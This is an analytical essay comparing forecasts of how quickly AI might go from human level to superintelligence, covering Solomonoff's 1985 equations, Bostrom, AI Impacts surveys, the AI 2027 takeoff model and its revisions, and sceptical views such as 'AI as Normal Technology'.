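The sample was not random, and 157 invitees did not take part, so the numbers can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field alone grouped the answers into themes, and the team used Claude to classify people's positions on the main questions. The reasons people gave are more useful than the counts. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use, mainly because releasing them would help competitors and computing power is scarce. If they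 are right, public benchmarks will increasingly lag behind the companies' internal models, and measurements like METR's will depend on how much access the companies allow.

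## Forecasts of the time from human level to far beyond it

Forecasts of how long AI would take to go from human ability to far beyond it range from days to decades, partly because forecasters measure different intervals. Some start counting when a machine matches a single scientist, others when AI can do all of a company's coding, and some stop counting only when the whole economy has changed.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

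Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the mathematics of machine learning, made one of the earliest forecasts with explicit equations. Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, called it arguably the first formal model of what people now call the technological singularity.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) lists a series of milestones, starting with the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, where modern AI research began. Solomonoff expected the next, a general theory of problem solving, within 50 years and most likely within 2 to 25. Five to ten years after that, he expected machines to be able to work usefully on improving themselves and to read almost any English text. A few years later, a machine would solve problems about as well as a person in fields such as mathematics and science. The last two milestones were a machine as capable as the whole computer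 science community and one many times as capable.

Solomonoff thought that going from one human-level machine to ten thousand would take about ten years, because the price of hardware halved every four years and the machines would help to build more of themselves. For the step after that, he used two equations:

dc/dt = R · x, d(ln x)/dt = A · c.

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and it starts at 1. The variable x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is the amount spent on new machines each year. In the first equation, the community grows faster when hardware is cheaper. In the second, hardware gets cheaper faster when the community is larger. When A is 0.173, a community of the original size halves the price of computing power every four years, and one twice as large halves it every two.

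Each process speeds up the other, so c reaches infinity at a definite time. If the yearly budget could buy machines equal to the whole community at the starting price (R = 1), this takes 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Solomonoff used the middle case, with a budget of $10 million a year and a starting price of $100 million.

He did not expect anything to become infinite, since infinities in science usually mean the equations have stopped working. But he thought a hundredfold increase within the 11 years was very likely. It would then take about 21 years in total to go from one machine equal to one person to AI equal to a hundred times the computer science community.

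His equations make the hundredfold increase look less likely than he suggested. In the middle case, the community is only ten times its original size 14 months before the infinity point, and it reaches 100 times about six weeks before. The price of computing would have to fall roughly a hundredfold in the year between those dates, which leaves little time to design new chips and build factories for them. If the price kept halving every four years, the community would grow only about fourfold in 11 years.

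### Bostrom's three speeds and the surveys

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by how much people could do during them. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, so governments could negotiate and set up new institutions. A moderate one lasts months or years, which is enough time to react but not to study the problem at length. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days, so people would have to rely on whatever they had prepared. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one.

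By his standard, most takeoffs that people now call fast are moderate. So is Paul Christiano's "slow" takeoff, in which the world economy doubles in four years.

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about the period after unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of that point, and a 50% chance within thirty. In 2022 the thirty-year figure was 60%. AI Impacts also asked whether global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. The median answers in 2016 were 20% within two years and 80% within thirty, so respondents thought such a speedup was more likely than vastly superhuman machines.

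AI Impacts also described the feedback loop to some respondents and asked whether it could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. In 2023 a small majority gave this argument at least an "about even" chance of being broadly correct. The answers to the two-year and thirty-year questions suggest slower progress, and the difference may come from the wording. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) points out that the 2023 survey's median arrival date for AGI was either 2047 or 2116, depending on how the question defined it. The surveys are reasonable evidence that most researchers did not expect a takeoff of a year or two, but weak evidence for any particular length.

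### The one-year takeoff behind AI 2027

The forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario is much shorter. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated that AI would take about a year to go from a "superhuman coder" to superintelligence, even if training compute did not grow.

A superhuman coder does the coding for AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, and is cheap enough for the company to run 30 copies for every human researcher. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for all AI research, including choosing experiments. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the median one. Artificial superintelligence has a similar lead over the best human professional in every kind of mental work. The forecast period therefore starts somewhat before strong AI, since a superhuman coder may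 still have poor judgement about research.

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long human researchers would need without help from AI and with a fixed stock of chips. They then estimated how much the AI available at each milestone would speed up that work.

| Step | Human-only time (median) | Speed-up at the start | Speed-up at the end | Calendar time (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
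| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 | 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 | 2,000 | 0.16 years |

If a step would take people H years, and the speed-up rises exponentially from m₁ to m₂ as the work gets done, the calendar time is

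H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁).

The second step takes 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) / ln 10, or about 0.3 years. The three steps together cover 118 years of human research in less than a year.

The result depends on the speed-up continuing to grow. The same research would take almost 24 years if the speed-up stayed at 5, and about five years if it rose to 25 and stopped there.

The human-only times are also sensitive to small changes in assumptions. Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that when AI matched a company's median researcher, AI research would have accumulated the equivalent of ten years' work at the 2025 pace, and that matching the best researcher would take five more. Total effort would then have grown by a factor of 1.5. They assumed that a step twice as large requires multiplying effort by 1.5 twice, so effort must rise from 15 years to about 34, which is 19 more. If the first step took ten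 years instead of five, the second would take 60.

Their 80% interval for the whole takeoff runs from three months to more than 70 years, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave longer medians for the first two steps, of 0.55 years and one year.

### Where the speed-ups come from

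Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the speed-up from a superhuman AI researcher in three ways. They first multiplied guesses about separate effects, such as smaller experiments and fewer bugs, and got 417, which they rejected as too high. A chain of estimates based on informal surveys gave 26. The third estimate started from the roughly tenfold software speed-up implied by the five researchers' answers that Forethought also used. They multiplied this by 2.5, because every copy of the AI would be as good as the company's best researcher, and got 24.

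Forethought's own median was only 8. Kokotajlo and Lifland had some reason to go higher, because they were describing a more capable system. But they got the factor of 2.5 by asking eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and halving their median answer.

Critics have applied Amdahl's law to the forecast, arguing that any work people still do at the old pace would cap the speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the process can change. For example, an AI that never sped up the coding of experiments could still more than double the pace of progress if it chose much better experiments. This is a good reply if much better experiments exist. They think the best possible judgement about experiments could be at least 1,000 times as productive as that of the best people, mainly because they see no sign that the gains level off at the top of the human range. Their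 evidence within that range is the opinion of friends, who thought the best researchers' judgement was worth about three times the median.

They also disagree with other forecasters about r, the returns to research effort. Their estimates imply an r of about 4, compared with 1.2 in Forethought's simulation. Most estimates of r measure how much less computing power a newer method needs to match an old result. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that this leaves out abilities the old method could never have reached, just as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years without matching the best chess programs. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whose argument they summarise, think r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for the need for data and experiments. In that case, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

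Other critics reject the scenario as a whole. Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying a Guardian report. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) forecasts instead that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself at the end of 2027. If METR's finding that AI has substantially sped up Anthropic's progress is right, it already counts against that forecast.

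### How events have compared with AI 2027

The AI 2027 team has since replaced the forecast with the AI Futures Project model, in which the length of takeoff depends mainly on "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. In the model, takeoff is fast if AI's research taste improves faster than good ideas become harder to find. With Eli Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance of going from full automation of coding to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mostly because the model left out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on takeoff speed than on arrival dates.

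The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. The best score on a coding benchmark in mid-2025 was 74.5%, against a predicted 85%, while OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. At 65% of the pace, the scenario's one-year takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With slower growth in computing power and staff taken into account, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo's median for the length of takeoff was still about one year, and Lifland's was about two.

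Stretching the takeoff in this way assumes that slow progress before the takeoff means a slow takeoff. But the scenario's takeoff is fast because of AI systems that did not exist in 2025, so the grades for that year test how soon the takeoff might start rather than how long it would last.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70% and 90%. It also began simulating the time needed to train each new model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. One of the forecasters, Brendan Halstead, then adjusted his own results for things the forecasting model leaves out. He capped most of his simulated takeoffs at two, five or ten years to allow for AI's help with hardware, and gave a quarter of them a minimum of six months to allow for unknown delays.

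Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts again after METR's November report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows progress. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of one before 2029 at 50%.

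Uplift was one of the areas furthest behind schedule in the February grading. A commenter in a Second Thoughts discussion, apparently one of the graders, said the score was low mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Uplift now provides the main evidence that events are ahead of schedule, and that evidence depends on METR's uncertain estimate for one company. The forecasters warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted that any would change the main conclusions.

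### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for a slow transition in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. Methods can improve in months, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic and social effects to take decades, as they did with electricity and computers.

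Electric motors are one of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples. Factory owners gained little by replacing a central steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings around the flow of production, put a small motor on each machine, and trained workers differently. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to need similar changes before benefiting fully from AI.

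Safety concerns also slow adoption where mistakes can do serious harm. One company's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Developers can find such problems only through real-world use, and hospitals cannot responsibly start that at full scale.

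Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, similarly says in the HotNews.ro article that AI would need many more practical skills for dealing with a complicated world before a scenario like AI 2027 could happen. He adds that enormous inertia would delay full social change.

This is a strong argument about hospitals and factories, but a takeoff could start where there are few obstacles to adoption. An AI company can use its own model the day it finishes training, without a regulator's approval, and Anthropic's switch to mostly AI-written code took little more than a year. So a takeoff inside a company could take a year even if adoption elsewhere took decades.

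Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that can rise far above the human level. They argue that people's power has always come mostly from their tools, and that people will have AI as a tool too. They think chance limits everyone in some tasks, such as predicting political events, so AI could do little better than a well-trained human team. That may be true of politics, but it is less convincing for AI research, where a program can often check whether a new method works and nobody has shown that people are near the limit.

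The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters, has asked about AI's effects by particular dates rather than about takeoff. The median expert expected AI to matter about as much by 2040 as electricity or the car. Anyone who expected superintelligence in the early 2030s would presumably have predicted a much larger effect. But an expert who thought strong AI would arrive after 2040 could give the median answer and still believe in a very fast takeoff.

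### How fast physical technology would follow

Ajeya Cotra thinks many people who disagree about the danger of AI now agree that some form of AGI is close, but disagree about what would happen next. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would then bring if AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields in 2028.

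On the fast view, AI improves its own software while physical technology hardly changes at first. Within months AI far surpasses people, and it then needs only days to months to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical work of making chips and machines before progress can become self-reinforcing. Even on this view, the world becomes unrecognisable within several years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, because they think automated science would speed up research only modestly or just keep it from slowing down.

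The disagreement depends on how many rounds of experiments an AI would still need. In an invented example, developing a new battery material takes 20 rounds. In each round, chemists spend three weeks designing a candidate and ten weeks making and testing it, so the project lasts five years. An AI that designs candidates instantly but still needs all 20 rounds finishes in 200 weeks, only 1.3 times as fast. One that also chooses candidates well enough to need only four rounds takes 40 weeks, which is 6.5 times as fast. Even if its first candidate always worked, making and testing it would take ten weeks, which limits the speed-up to a factor of 26.

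Better thinking can therefore speed up physical research a great deal, but the slowest test sets a limit. To produce centuries of progress in a few months, an AI would also have to shorten the tests or replace them with simulations accurate enough to trust. Some tests would be easier to replace than others, so some technologies would probably advance much faster than others.

Erdil and Barnett argue that research and development accounts for only about 20% of growth in labour productivity, and that most of the rest comes from giving workers more equipment. If so, even a great many inventions would not transform the economy until someone had built the factories to make them. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that most of AI's economic value may eventually come from outside research, but they expect research to produce huge new capabilities first. These could include robots that build factories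 faster, which is one reason Lifland thinks a takeoff that stalls in software could still reach superintelligence within three years.

### Comparing the intervals

| Forecast | Clock starts | Clock stops | Method | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff, 1985 | One machine matches one person in science | 100 times the computer science community | Equations for the price of hardware | About 21 years |
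| Bostrom, 2014 | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | General argument | More likely minutes to years than decades |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | Machines vastly better at all professions | Researchers' opinions | 60% chance within 30 years |
| Davidson, 2023 | AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could do all of them | Economic model and judgement | About 3 years |
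| Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025 | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | Human research time divided by speed-ups | About 1 year |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Full automation of coding | Superintelligence | Simulation and judgement | 30% chance within 1 year, 60% within 3 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | New AI methods | Large economic and social effects | History of technology | Decades |

The AI Impacts survey measures from a late starting point, when machines can already do everything more cheaply than people. That should make the remaining interval shorter, yet the researchers' answers are among the longest. Different definitions therefore cannot explain their disagreement with Kokotajlo and Lifland.

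Cotra thinks people who say that AGI is a year or two away often define it as a less capable system, which makes their takeoff look longer because they measure it from an earlier point. Some forecasts of automated research don't cover takeoff. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) covers only the time until AI can do the research, because its model does not treat research taste as a separate skill that could keep improving afterwards.

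### What the record of forecasts is worth

Early AI researchers were often far too optimistic about when machines would match people. Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty. But Muehlhauser found that later writers have exaggerated this optimism. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% thought adult human-level intelligence was more than 50 years away.

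In 1970 Life magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would arrive in three to eight years, reach genius level within months, and have incalculable powers a few months later. Minsky denied saying this, and Muehlhauser doubts the article's accuracy because it contains many errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

These failed forecasts were about when strong AI would arrive. Nobody can yet score a forecast of how long it would then take to get far beyond human level, because strong AI, strictly defined, has not arrived. A forecaster who was wrong about the date could still be right about the interval, though repeated mistakes about the date are a reason to doubt anyone's understanding of what the remaining steps require.

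Forecasts based on hardware trends have been more accurate than forecasts of discoveries. Solomonoff expected the hardware for one human brain to cost about $10,000 in 2025. He was off by only a small factor if Hans Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power is right, but by a factor of thousands if an emulation has to track every neuron's spikes. Language models learned to read almost any English text without the general theory of problem solving that he thought would probably have to come first.

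The AI 2027 team's forecasting record is mixed and still short. In December 2025 the team moved its date for full automation of coding three to five years later, mostly because it had changed its model. By AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the November update brought automated research forward again. It is good practice to revise forecasts when the evidence changes, but these revisions are as large as the takeoff the team is trying to forecast. Its one-year and two-year medians are therefore a better guide to what its assumptions imply than to how long a takeoff would last.

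Researchers will be able to test some of those assumptions before a takeoff ends. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect software to improve five times as fast once AI can do all of a company's coding. If it improved only twice as fast, and the later speed-ups were proportionally smaller, their one-year takeoff would last two and a half years.
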